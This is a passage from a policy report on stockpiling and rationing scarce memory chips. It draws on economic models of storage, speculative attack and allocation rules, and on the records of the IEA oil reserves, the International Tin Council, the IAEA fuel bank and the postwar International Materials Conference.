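Companies also store chips, but they hold fewer when they expect a government to step in. In the invented memory example, a private firm spends 25 cents on storage for an expected gain of 40 cents. If a public reserve were big enough to keep the shortage price at double instead of triple, the expected gain would drop to 20 cents, which is less than the cost. Firms would then reduce their stocks until the expected price increase covered their costs again. A million chips in the public reserve would therefore add fewer than a million to the total.

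Wright and Williams (1982), in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*, argue that public storage is justified only if something distorts the private market, such as a price ceiling that the government cannot credibly rule out. A firm that fears a ceiling in the next crisis expects less profit from storage and holds too little, and a public stock can make up much of the difference. Threats to punish hoarding also discourage private storage. Wright and Prakash, in *The fallacy of price interventions*, list such penalties among the many measures governments used in grain and other commodity markets during the last century. The proposed penalties for "excessive stockpiling" by chip buyers would likewise discourage companies from holding chips as insurance against shortages.

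Another justification for a reserve is that a company counts only its own losses when deciding how many chips to store. A telephone operator that runs out of chips loses some revenue, but people who cannot call an ambulance lose much more. This supports a reserve for critical services better than one for laptops.

The amount of private stock a chip reserve would displace depends on how much companies hold. Carmakers held very little before the 2021 shortage. According to Ford, they had cut their chip orders when car sales stopped in spring 2020, and makers of consumer electronics bought the unsold chips. A small public stock for carmakers would have displaced little then, but it could displace more now if they have since built up inventories.

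Private firms could also undo a reserve's work by buying and storing the chips it releases. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* finds that this does not happen with oil. In its simulations, firms build up stocks during a disruption but do not absorb what the government releases, because the release lowers the price and slightly weakens their incentive to hoard. The result concerns the release of a stock, not the years before, when displacement happens.

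### Why speculators attack a fixed price

Speculators can also suddenly empty a buffer stock that promises a fixed price, as *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack* (Salant, 1980) shows. Suppose a reserve holds 100 million memory chips, promises to sell them at $20 and loses 5 million a month to ordinary buyers. Without speculation, it would last 20 months, and then the price would jump. Traders who expect the jump want to buy at $20 just before it happens. Each tries to buy before the chips run out, and together they buy all the remaining stock in one rush.

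Salant's model predicts when the attack will come. The official price is *P̄*, and *P*(*S*) is the price the market would set if private owners held a stock *S*. If *S* is large, *P*(*S*) is below *P̄*, so nobody would gain by attacking. The attack comes when the reserve has shrunk to *S\**, where *P*(*S\**) = *P̄*. If *S\** is 40 million chips in the example, the reserve lasts 12 months instead of 20.

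Salant also considers goods whose supply varies at random, like a harvest. If average sales at the official price match average supply, the stock drifts up and down and eventually falls to *S\**, however large it is at the start. In the same way, a gambler playing a fair game against an infinitely rich opponent eventually goes broke. When Salant wrote, speculators had already attacked official stocks of gold, silver and tin, and the international tin stock collapsed in 1985.

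The US government sold gold at a fixed $35 an ounce from 1934 until 1968, when speculators rushed to buy it and the government stopped selling, keeping part of its stock. Salant calculates that speculators rush to buy sooner if they expect the government to hold some back. If a chip reserve kept its last third for defence, buyers would therefore have an incentive to buy up the other two thirds earlier.

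Salant defends the speculators because they sell the stock gradually at rising prices, which prevents a sudden jump. But a hospital that had counted on buying at $20 would still have to pay more. Salant also assumes that storage costs nothing, but chips lose value as they age, so hoarding them is less attractive than hoarding gold, and the attack would come later. Most of the proposed chip stockpiles would commit their operators to supplying chips but not to a fixed price, so the operators could avoid an attack by selling at the market price. If they sold for less, they would need a rule for deciding who could buy.

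### Why buyers ask for more than they need

The obvious rationing rule, giving every buyer the same fraction of its order, encourages buyers to exaggerate. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) prove this in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, using a model in which identical retailers place orders before they know how much the manufacturer will produce. If it produces too little, each retailer gets a share in proportion to its order, so every retailer orders more than it would if supply were unlimited.

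Suppose there are 100 units for three buyers who need 60, 50 and 40.

| Rule and orders | Buyer A (needs 60) | Buyer B (needs 50) | Buyer C (needs 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, all honest | 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Proportional, C asks for 80 | 31.6 | 26.3 | 42.1 |
| Proportional, all double their orders | 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Equal shares, whatever C asks for | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

By doubling its order, C gets more than it needs at the expense of A and B. If everyone doubles, the shares return to their original levels, but the seller receives orders for 300 units when the true need is 150. Buyers have inflated memory orders before. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* reports that DRAM orders soared after shortages in the 1980s, and that Apple's customers cancelled inflated orders as soon as scarce products became available. Some of the demand that memory makers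 cite in 2026 may disappear in the same way, though customers with take-or-pay contracts would have to pay for the excess they ordered.

Under the equal-share rule, a buyer that wants less than its share gets its full order, and the others divide what remains, so buyers gain nothing by exaggerating their demand. ZLC, a logistics institute in Zaragoza, describes laboratory experiments in which people playing retailers still ordered their true demand only 45 percent of the time under this rule, compared with less than 10 percent under proportional and similar rules.

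Equal shares can be wasteful or unfair, since A gets 56 percent of what it needs and C gets 83 percent. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) proves that no allocation rule that gives buyers an incentive to order truthfully can also maximise their total profit. Inflated orders may even help, because they can lead a supplier to build more capacity.

The choice of rule also changes what an audit has to check. Inspectors have to judge whether each buyer needs what it ordered if shares are proportional, but they have to check who the buyers are if shares are equal. If A registered as two companies, there would be four shares of 25, and A would get 50 units.

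Lee and colleagues suggest dividing scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with popular cars. A buyer's current order then doesn't affect its share, but Cachon and Lariviere show in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* that retailers still gain a larger future allocation by selling more now. For AI chips, the rule would also favour the cloud companies that bought the most in the past, and a country only starting to build data centres would get almost nothing.

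Another remedy is to make orders binding. Lee and colleagues describe contracts in which a buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks ahead, may change it by up to 30 percent after four weeks and by up to 15 percent four weeks later, and then must keep to it. Memory makers are also checking orders, and in January they were asking customers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). These checks are a private audit of recipients, and they give three sellers a detailed view of their customers' business.

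Buyers can empty a reserve even when they order only what they want. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) studied 73 large Chinese supermarkets that shared one distribution centre, using records for 3,251 combinations of store and product over 1,370 days. The centre filled orders in the sequence it received them, so stores had no reason to exaggerate their orders, but their managers could see the centre's stock. On a given day, a store had a 9.6 percent chance of ordering a product when the centre had plenty, and a 12.8 percent chance when the centre's stock was in its lowest tenth. The stores wanted the goods they ordered, but they rushed to order before the centre ran out, like depositors in a bank run.

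Lee and colleagues recommend that suppliers share information about stocks, because it calms buyers who fear a shortage that isn't coming. They concede that it won't determine who gets what in a real shortage, and the supermarket example suggests it can make a shortage worse. An auditor who published a chip reserve's stock every day might start a run on the reserve. Publishing the figures after a delay would reduce that risk and still let recipients check the allocator's record.

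### Selling to the highest bidder or rationing

Both sides of this argument can say that they want chips to go where the need is greatest. A high price leads buyers with little need to drop out, but it also drives out those with great need and little money. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, compares a market price with equal rations. He assumes that the supply is fixed and that the government cannot tell who needs what. His measure of the advantage of prices is

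*δ* = *V*[*ε*] − *B*²*p*²*V*[*λ*]

The first term measures how much needs vary between people. In the second term, *λ* is the value of an extra dollar to a buyer, *B* is how strongly buyers respond to price, and *p* is the price at which supply meets demand. *λ* is higher for the poor. Prices do better than rations when *δ* is positive and worse when it is negative.

Suppose, as an invented example, that needs vary by 10 units around the average and differences in wealth shift purchases by 8. Then *δ*, the square of the first number minus the square of the second, is 100 − 64 = 36, and prices allocate better than rations. If the shortage worsens and the price rises by half, the effect of wealth grows from 8 to 12. *δ* then falls to 100 − 144 = −44, and rations allocate better. Other things being equal, the case for rationing therefore gets stronger as prices rise.

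Chip buyers have very different needs, which favours allocating chips by price. Prices also make buyers economise. Motorola gave its latest Edge phone half the storage of the previous model to keep costs down, according to Hindustan Times. But buyers differ enormously in wealth. The think tank CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists, whose work may be valuable without earning much money.

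Weitzman leaves out how high prices can pay for new factories and who receives the extra revenue, both of which matter a great deal for chips. He warns that the second might be the most important consideration of all. In 2026 the extra revenue goes mainly to three memory makers. A government could instead tax the extra profit and use it to help poorer buyers.

The memory market also doesn't work by price alone. W5 lost its servers because it was a small customer, and the head of the carmaker Karma flew to South Korea four times in six months to court a supplier. This looks more like a queue in which important customers can push in. *Queues, Rations, and Market* (Sah, 1987) extends Weitzman's comparison to queues, but everyone can see the order of an ordinary queue, unlike the order in which memory suppliers serve their customers.

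### Politics

In most of these models, the allocator announces a rule and follows it. The agricultural economist Scott Irwin thinks this makes them misleading. In *There They Go Again* (2024), he calls buffer stocks in practice "abysmal failures" without exception, partly because governments avoid releasing stocks as prices rise for fear of angering producers, who profit from high prices. His verdict is sweeping, and it concerns schemes that try to steady prices, not emergency stocks. South Korea would face similar pressure if it helped run a reserve, because its two largest chipmakers profit from the memory shortage. Countries that only buy chips would probably press for early releases, especially before elections.

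Most of the models also assume many competing sellers, but DRAM has three big makers. They could respond to a large public stock by producing less, or they could welcome one whose managers bought chips whenever prices were low.

In Weitzman's model, the government gives everyone the same ration because it knows nothing about them. The officials who ran a chip reserve would know who each recipient was, so they could put hospitals first but could also punish a country over an unrelated trade dispute.

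## Records of international reserves of oil, tin and nuclear fuel

Governments have run international reserves of oil, tin and nuclear fuel, with different results. The 32 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) hold emergency oil stocks and have jointly released oil from them six times. The International Tin Council bought and sold tin to steady its price until it ran out of money in 1985. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, keeps a stock of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that no country is known to have used.

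### The oil-sharing treaty

Industrial countries failed to respond jointly to the 1973–74 oil crisis because the OECD, to which they belonged, needed a unanimous decision first, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in a history of its first twenty years. They founded the IEA in 1974 under a treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, designed to start oil sharing unless most of them voted to stop it. Each member had to hold enough oil to replace 60 days of net imports, and the IEA's governing board raised this to 90 days from 1980.

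Sharing starts when the members together lose, or can expect to lose, oil equal to 7 percent of their normal consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the loss reaches 12 percent. A member that suffers a large loss on its own can also claim oil from the others, but must absorb the first 7 percent itself.

The treaty gives each member a "supply right" equal to its consumption after the cut minus what it must draw from its own reserve. The members divide the total drawdown in proportion to their required reserves. Suppose Countries A and B each normally use 100 units of oil a day. A imports all of it and B imports half. An embargo then reduces A's supply by 20 units, or 10 percent of their combined use.

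| Units of oil a day | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Oil still available | 80 | 100 |
| Consumption after the 7 percent cut | 93 | 93 |
| Drawn from own reserve | 4 | 2 |
| Supply right | 89 | 91 |
| Transfer under the treaty | receives 9 | gives up 9 |

Both countries end up using 93 units. If A had let its reserve run down, its supply right would still be 89, because the formula assumes that every member holds the stock it promised. A would therefore have less to use, without anyone having to accuse it of neglect or fine it.

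The IEA's staff decide whether the loss is large enough to trigger sharing, and members' representatives review the finding. Sharing then goes ahead within 24 days unless the governing board blocks it, which requires about three-quarters of the members and 60 percent of the votes. A member's votes depend partly on its oil consumption. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes in the treaty's table, far more than any other member, but cannot block sharing alone.

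The IEA's staff have some discretion. In 1980 its executive director, Ulf Lantzke, told members that the system was meant for events such as embargoes, wars and major natural disasters, not for strikes or normal market forces. If a chip treaty were read the same way, it would cover a blockade of Taiwan but probably not the memory shortage of 2026.

### Six releases, but apparently no formal sharing

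The IEA had never activated the sharing system by the mid-1990s, when it wrote its history. Some members had lost more than 7 percent of their supply by then, and Sweden formally asked for help in 1979, but governments found other solutions each time. The system appears to have stayed unused since. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions, in which members mainly put stocks on the market instead of assigning oil to particular countries.

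| Collective action | Cause | Volume in barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | US share: about 17 million sold, of almost 34 million ordered |
| 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million planned |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | US share: 30 million |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million pledged |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million pledged |
| March 2026 | Iran war | 400 million pledged, 349 million released by early November |

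The 2005 figure comes from the Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases*, and the 2022 figures come from Hellenic Shipping News' *IEA’s collective oil stock release remains active, no plans for extra release* (2022). Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* gives the volume released in 2026 and an expected final total of about 420 million barrels.

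The 2026 crisis was the kind of emergency the treaty's founders had in mind. From March to September, world oil output averaged eight million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). That drop equals between 7 and 8 percent of the previous year's world demand. The treaty's 7 percent threshold applies to the members' losses, not the world's, so this does not prove that the members passed it, but they still chose to sell stocks.

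Selling reserve oil is simpler than sharing it, because nobody has to decide which country gets which tanker, but it gives the IEA little power over buyers. The extra oil lowers the price for everyone, including countries outside the IEA, although rich buyers can still outbid poor ones. The treaty's sharing formula is a detailed model for dividing scarce chips, but there is no record of how governments behave when it requires them to give up their own supplies.

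### Checking the oil stocks

Members regularly report their oil stocks to the IEA's staff, and a committee of all the members reviews the figures. Members also review one another's stockholding arrangements every five years. The governing board can press countries that have fallen short. After some members missed the target in 1993, it urged them to catch up and to provide definite timetables. The board's recommendations are not binding and the treaty contains no fines, but according to the IEA's history, most members have fully complied over the years.

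The rule they check is lenient. Governments can count oil that companies hold for their ordinary business and oil stored abroad under an agreement with the host country. The board can also relax the rule. After the 2022 releases, it suspended the 90-day duty and advised members not to refill their stocks yet, so that they would not compete for the oil they had just released.

The treaty also requires governments to collect information from oil companies, including their prices, costs and stocks, and how they divide supplies among customers. Individual sales and customer lists are exempt. A chip treaty with the same clause would require Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to reveal how they decide who gets memory. At present, most of the information goes from customers to the memory makers, who ask them to name the end users.

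### How the purpose of the US reserve stretched

The Strategic Petroleum Reserve is the US government's emergency stock of crude oil. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a president can order sales from it after finding a "severe energy supply interruption", but Congress has to approve refilling it. Critics accused President Joe Biden of using it to win votes when he announced the release of 50 million barrels in November 2021.

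Biden said demand was recovering from the pandemic faster than supply. Petrol cost $3.40 a gallon, over a dollar more than a year earlier, according to the Sherbrooke Record's *How the Strategic Petroleum Reserve impacts oil and gas prices*. The energy research group EPRINC notes that his government coordinated the release with China, India, Japan and South Korea, but not through the IEA. Dan Brouillette, energy secretary under Donald Trump, said the only emergency he could see was "a political emergency", as Planetizen's *Biden Orders Release from Strategic Petroleum Reserve* reports. An association of American oil producers also objected to using the reserve to influence petrol prices, though its members gain when those prices are high.

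Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave Biden a stronger case in 2022. He formally found a severe supply interruption and announced a release of 180 million barrels, the largest in the reserve's history up to then. But the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Oil Releases* describes the second emergency sale of that spring as part of a plan to deal with high fuel prices. The IEA says its own system is "not a tool for price intervention".

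The two aims are hard to separate, because most people experience an oil shortage as a high price. American law therefore makes a severe price increase part of the test for an emergency sale. It also requires a significant loss of supply, as the Heritage Foundation's *Biden’s Strategic Petroleum Reserve Sale Is Shoddy Shortcut, Not Needed Course Correction* points out, and the case for the 2021 sale was weak on that requirement.

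The US Treasury estimated that the releases had lowered petrol prices by 13 to 31 cents a gallon by July 2022, according to USAFacts' *Did releasing oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve impact gas prices?*. The Treasury was assessing its own government's policy, so the estimate deserves some caution. Petrol cost 20 cents more three months after the first announcement than before it, but it might have cost more still without the releases.

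Congress has also stretched the reserve's purpose by ordering sales to help pay for unrelated laws. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, found that the reserve had released more than 500 million barrels since 1985, nearly 70 percent of them between 2014 and 2025. Only a little over half of the oil was for emergencies. GAO also reports that Congress has not specified its priorities for the reserve or identified a target size. A government short of money would be similarly tempted to sell a stock of memory chips that had tripled in value.

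### Pressure between allies in 2026

The IEA (2026) listed the March 2026 pledges by country, which made them easy to compare. They total 426 million barrels, including 172.2 million from the United States and 79.8 million from Japan. Canada and Mexico contributed by producing more oil. By mid-October members had released about 330 million barrels and still had about 100 million to release, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

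By then diesel had become the scarcest fuel. The Trump administration told Germany and France to release diesel from their emergency stocks or face a possible ban on American diesel exports, according to The Business Times' *US tells France and Germany to release diesel stocks* (2026). American officials believed the two countries had not kept their earlier promises. Trump also wanted lower fuel prices at home before the November elections. Germany's economy ministry said the IEA had not asked it for the diesel.

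This resembles two of the four signs of control. Europe had come to depend on American fuel and had few other suppliers, because it had banned Russian imports and the war had cut supplies from the Middle East. And although releasing diesel was obviously related to the shortage, the timing was partly due to an American election. But the United States' power came from its position as an exporter, not from the IEA. Even if an audit of the IEA had found every barrel in place and every rule obeyed, the threat would have been just as strong.

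Germany and France made some concessions. On 2 October the G7 group of large industrial democracies agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel coming first. Its members also repeated a promise not to restrict energy exports to one another, according to Occhino's *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (2026). JPMorgan analysts soon concluded that members had already promised most of this oil in March, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). EU governments agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. Published figures made it hard to present an old promise as new. They also showed which members were behind, which gave the United States grounds for its complaint.

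The US reserve fell to about 284 million barrels, its lowest since 1982, and will drop to about 243 million once the US has delivered the rest of its pledge. Occhino adds that the energy secretary has warned that drawing the reserve down too far could damage the salt caverns that hold the oil.

### Tin: a buffer stock that ran out of money

The tin agreements were more ambitious, because their members tried to control the price at all times. From 1956 the International Tin Council, whose members included producing and consuming countries, set a floor and a ceiling price, and the manager of its buffer stock traded tin to keep the price between them. Each producing country also had an output quota, according to The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*.

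The sixth and last tin agreement took effect in July 1982. The new buffer stock received 27,666 tonnes of tin from the old one, according to SUNS (1987), a news service that covers trade negotiations. Governments paid for the stock through contributions and loan guarantees, and the Council could borrow more. But the floor price was too high. It encouraged production and discouraged use, so the manager had to keep buying.

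On 24 October 1985 the manager announced that he could no longer meet his commitments. The Council had spent its cash and borrowed more than £900 million, according to McFadden's *The Collapse of Tin*, and member governments had not approved more money. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) puts the debt at almost £900 million, and a British minister told Parliament that the Council had gross commitments of over £800 million (Hansard, 1986).

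The price of tin fell from about £8,900 to £5,500 a tonne. If the manager had borrowed to buy a tonne at the old price, selling it at the new one would have left him £3,400 short. His stock had seemed valuable only because he was holding up the price himself. The Tin Council's price was too high, and it ran out of money while it still had plenty of tin, unlike the reserve in Salant's model of a speculative attack, which runs out of goods because its price is too low.

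Accounts differ on how much the members knew. Regulators had known of the Council's financial problems for at least eighteen months, and some members had doubts but did not press them. A columnist in The Spectator (1987) demanded that the British government, itself a member, publish the documents and establish whether members "knew or should have known" that the Council was out of its depth. The trade secretary said in a statement recorded in Hansard that the executive chairman alone made the final decision to stop buying.

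The danger was in the loans and the promises to buy, so an inspector who only counted the tin in the warehouses would have missed it. A chip reserve made up of rights to future output could have the same problem. Its warehouse might be empty while its take-or-pay contracts obliged it to buy billions of dollars' worth of memory after the price had fallen. Its auditors would have to see its contracts and debts as well as its chips.

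Outsiders had little recourse against the Council, which claimed sovereign immunity, the protection that states have against lawsuits. British courts ruled that its members were not liable for its debts. Banks and metal dealers settled in December 1989 for a fraction of what they had claimed. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* reports that thousands of miners in Bolivia, Britain, Indonesia and Thailand lost their jobs.

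The scheme showed two signs of control, since it was permanent and outsiders could not properly check or appeal its decisions. But buyers could get tin elsewhere, and the Council did not dictate how they behaved. Quotas gave it more power over its producing members, but it had none over producers that stayed outside. Within a few years of the crash, Brazil and China were mining around 40 percent of the world's tin, and neither belonged to the group of producers trying to limit exports.

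*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* concludes that commodity agreements need realistic prices and control of a high proportion of production. Realistic prices would make a scheme gentler, but officials whose price target was failing might well prefer more control over production, which would make the scheme more powerful without requiring them to admit that the price was wrong. According to SUNS, developing countries argued that a planned international fund for commodities would have prevented the collapse. More money would have delayed it, but the manager would have kept buying tin because the floor price was unchanged.

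### Nuclear fuel: a last resort with written conditions

The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the material used to make fuel for most nuclear power plants. That is enough to power a large city for three years, according to The Astana Times. The IAEA owns the uranium and stores it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan.

Donors pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036, according to the IAEA. They include the United States, the European Union, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million each and Norway gave $5 million, as AsiaNews (2015) reports. Paying so far ahead prevents donors from using each year's budget to influence who gets fuel.

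A country can apply for uranium only if the fuel supply to a nuclear power plant has been disrupted and it cannot buy fuel on the commercial market. It must also be complying with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which IAEA inspectors account for all its nuclear material. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these criteria, which the agency's board of governors approved in advance, according to an IAEA factsheet (2017). The country then pays for the uranium.

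Nobody had requested fuel from the IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan since it opened in December 2019, the plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may have reassured countries without supplying any fuel, but that is hard to prove. Its record also doesn't show whether the IAEA's director general would send fuel to a country that the bank's main donors disliked. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with China and Russia to get shipments out.

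One objection to the bank is that it could pressure countries to give up enriching their own uranium. Enrichment plants can make material for bombs as well as reactor fuel, so many governments would like fewer countries to have them. The IAEA says the bank does not affect any member's right to build its own fuel facilities. An official of the Nuclear Threat Initiative agreed, but also said in a statement published by the group that "we hope it will give them the confidence" not to build an enrichment plant.

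The written rules support the IAEA, since a country with its own enrichment plant can still apply to the fuel bank. But powerful governments could apply pressure outside those rules by telling a country that it no longer had any excuse for enriching uranium, and an audit of the bank would not detect that pressure. A chip reserve could create the same pressure if its richest members began to argue that the others did not need their own factories.

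The safeguards condition comes closer to the first sign of control, because a country can run short of fuel for reasons unrelated to inspections. But there is a good reason for the condition, since without it the bank might supply a weapons programme. The IAEA inspects the recipients and decides who gets the fuel, but this gives the agency little power, because the bank is a last resort and most countries will never need it. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would attach similar conditions to the main supply of AI chips, where refusal would do far more harm.

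### How chips differ

Oil is still useful after decades in storage. It circulates naturally in the salt caverns of the US reserve, which helps maintain its quality, according to Fox Business' *Oil in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve falls to lowest level since 1983*. Low-enriched uranium also keeps for a long time, as an IAEA official explains in The Astana Times' *IAEA Assures Kazakh Public Uranium Bank Will Be Safe, Secure Facility*. The fuel bank's uranium can therefore stay in storage until 2036 even if nobody buys any before then. A chip reserve could remain useful that long only if its manager rotated the stock.

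Commodities also come in fewer kinds than chips. The sixth tin agreement, published by the United Nations, defined tin metal as refined tin of at least 99.75 percent purity, and any tonne that met the standard could replace any other. Oil is less uniform, which caused trouble in 2026. Of the roughly 1.1 billion barrels that IEA governments still held in October, only a little over 200 million were diesel, and the American contribution was entirely crude oil. With refineries damaged or already running hard, crude was a poor substitute for diesel. A reserve of ordinary DRAM would be even less help to a company short of HBM, because ordinary DRAM can't be converted into HBM.

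The oil treaty's trigger would not suit the present chip shortage. It compares oil supply with past consumption, so it responds to a loss of supply. Memory shipments were still growing slightly in the third quarter of 2026, so the treaty's test would not have detected a shortage. A trigger based on price would have worked, but it would have drawn the reserve into the same dispute about price control as the American oil releases.

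Many countries produce oil and tin. The price floor for tin failed because producers outside the agreement could increase their output, but having many producers helped in 2026, when Canada and Mexico could pump more oil. There are only three large DRAM makers, so a chip scheme would have fewer outsiders to undercut it but also fewer sources of extra supply. It would also need South Korea's cooperation more than the IEA needs any one member's. South Korea has only 4 of the 190 votes in the oil treaty's table, which reflects its position as an oil consumer. Its two big memory makers take about two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue, so it would have little reason to join a chip scheme on similar terms.

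## Records of international allocation: wartime materials and Covid vaccines

Governments have also shared out scarce goods without storing them. A committee estimates how much mines or factories will produce over the next few months and assigns each country a share. A chip scheme of this kind would avoid the cost of holding a stock that loses value every year. But the committee would have no chips itself, so whether a country received its share would depend on the producers' willingness to supply it.

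### Allied boards in the Second World War

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set up the Combined Raw Materials Board in January 1942 to plan how their countries used scarce materials. It had one British and one American member, and Canada later took part in many of its decisions. Its founding terms required both governments to carry out its recommendations. The board mostly handled problems that were difficult but not politically contentious. It closed at the end of 1945.

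Inside the United States, officials used a stricter method to divide steel, copper and aluminium. Under the War Production Board's Controlled Materials Plan, the army, the navy and other "claimant agencies" stated each quarter how much metal their programmes needed. The claims usually exceeded the supply, so the board cut them and gave each agency an allotment. The agency divided its allotment among its contractors, who passed parts of it on to their suppliers. The board kept accounts, as a bank does, so that no agency could assign more metal than it had been allotted. If the navy had an allotment of 1,000 tonnes of copper and had already assigned 900, it could authorise orders for only 100 more.

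Each order carried an allotment number, so officials could trace metal from the mill back to the agency that had claimed it, and inspectors did not have to reconstruct the trail afterwards. Companies had to take part because they had no other legal way to get the metal. The US government revived the plan during the Korean War, and today's priority-rated orders descend from it.

### The International Materials Conference

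Raw material prices rose by 60 percent between June 1950, when the Korean War began, and January 1951. In response, the United States, Britain and France invited the main producing and consuming countries to form a committee for each group of scarce materials. Together these committees made up the International Materials Conference, based in Washington. The first committee met in February 1951, and there were soon seven, with 28 member countries in total. The fullest account of the response is in the Council of Europe's *Work of the Organisation for European Economic cooperation* (1952).

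According to Stricker's *International Commodity Agreements* (1956), the founders kept the Conference outside the United Nations so that the Soviet Union and its allies would have no say in it. Within the non-communist world it was fairly inclusive. Each committee represented 80 to 90 percent of the production and use of its materials, and countries without a seat could put their case at a hearing. Israel had no seat, but the members agreed that it should receive 100 tonnes each of copper and zinc for the second quarter of 1952 (JTA, *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel*, 1952).

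The Conference regularly allocated seven materials: copper, zinc, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and sulphur. It also made a few emergency allocations of newsprint. To work out the shares, a committee sent a questionnaire about production, trade and consumption to the governments of up to seventy countries. It took each country's consumption in an agreed past period as a base, sometimes adding a small percentage for stocks. The committee met defence needs first and divided what was left.

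Countries gained little by inflating their ordinary requests, since supplies for ordinary use were divided by past consumption, much as a seller might divide goods by past sales. Defence claims were easier to abuse, because the committees accepted them without checking. Suppose two countries have the same past consumption and the supply is 100 units. If each claims 10 for defence, they split the other 80 equally and get 50 each. If one claims 30 instead, only 60 remain to split, so it gets 60 in total and the other gets 40. Members discussed screening defence claims but did not agree to it. A chip scheme that put "national security" first would have the same weakness, and governments would be even less willing to explain what their military AI systems needed.

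Like other rules based on past use, the formula favoured established buyers, though committees could adjust a country's base for special circumstances. The United States, Canada and Western Europe received about 90 percent of the copper allocated for the first quarter of 1952.

### Whether the allocations bound anyone

Britain's chancellor, Hugh Gaitskell, told Parliament that the committees had "no power except to make recommendations to Governments" (Hansard, 1951). New Zealand's agriculture minister, Keith Holyoake, thought this kept the committees fair. He wrote in *The International Materials Conference* (Papers Past) that each plan had to be reasonable enough for countries to accept it voluntarily, and that they always did.

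His account of the sulphur committee suggests that some countries accepted its plan reluctantly. In late 1951 its members reopened the formula, rejected several proposals and asked a working party of five countries to write a new one. Nine of the sixteen members recommended the result to their governments. Britain, India and three others passed it on without a recommendation, and Australia and Sweden said they could not recommend it. All the governments eventually accepted the plan, some with reservations.

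Governments were free to reject a recommendation, but it could become compulsory for companies if their government accepted it. According to Stricker, the US government used the Defense Production Act to apply the US share to American firms. A Detroit carmaker could therefore face a legal limit on its copper.

Officials called an importing country's allocation a "hunting licence". It allowed the country to buy a certain amount, but the country still had to find a seller, agree a price and pay in the right currency. Figures published in Hansard show that Britain obtained 98 percent of its sulphur allocation for the third quarter of 1951, 94 percent of its tungsten and 93 percent of its molybdenum. It expected 91 percent of its copper in the next quarter. Smaller countries may have done worse, because Britain had a seat on every committee and long-standing suppliers. Some of them complained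 that they could not fill their quotas.

The sulphur allocation was the most reliable because the United States produced about 80 percent of the supply, and American export officials followed the committee's plan. South Korea could make a memory-chip allocation similarly reliable by licensing its exports to match. But the recipients would then depend on Korean officials, and a change of government in Seoul could end the arrangement.

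The committees checked compliance by comparing the figures that governments sent in, which is how they found that some countries had imported less molybdenum than planned in the third quarter of 1951. The Council of Europe report mentions no inspectors, so a government that misreported its consumption probably ran little risk of being caught unless its trading partners' figures contradicted it. Outsiders could not check the committees either, because most committee papers were confidential, even from the other committees. The Central Group, which oversaw the creation of committees, could not overrule them or hear appeals.

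### Complaints from producers and from Congress

Producing countries often resisted. Chile joined the copper scheme only after the other countries let it sell a fifth of the output of its large mines, and all the output of its small ones, outside the allocation. Some tungsten producers rejected long-term contracts that would have guaranteed them a price in return for more investment. The wool committee could not agree on any plan, partly because exporters sold their wool at auction, where a price ceiling would not work. One exporting country said that if it had to hold down the price of wool, importers should hold down the prices of the manufactured goods it bought from them. South Korea could make a similar demand about the chipmaking equipment it imports.

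Britain also needed steel, but the Conference had no steel committee, so Britain had to bargain directly. Ticoulat (1952), in *Memorandum by the Deputy Administrator for International Materials Activities*, reports that the British minister Lord Cherwell told American officials in January 1952 that Britain needed steel for its defence obligations and its economy. Countries with less to offer in return could not count on getting such a meeting.

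The most damaging opposition came from the US Congress. Stricker says the Conference was seriously hampering American industries, and that Congress restricted its power over the economy when it amended the Defense Production Act in 1952. He worked for General Motors, which used a great deal of the allocated metals, so he had an interest in the dispute. President Harry Truman, however, said in a statement kept by the Truman Library (1952) that the amended law would still allow the United States to cooperate with its allies through the Conference. Nine days later, Congress's *Public Law 495* (1952) barred the State Department from spending any of its appropriation on taking part in the Conference.

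### How the Conference ended

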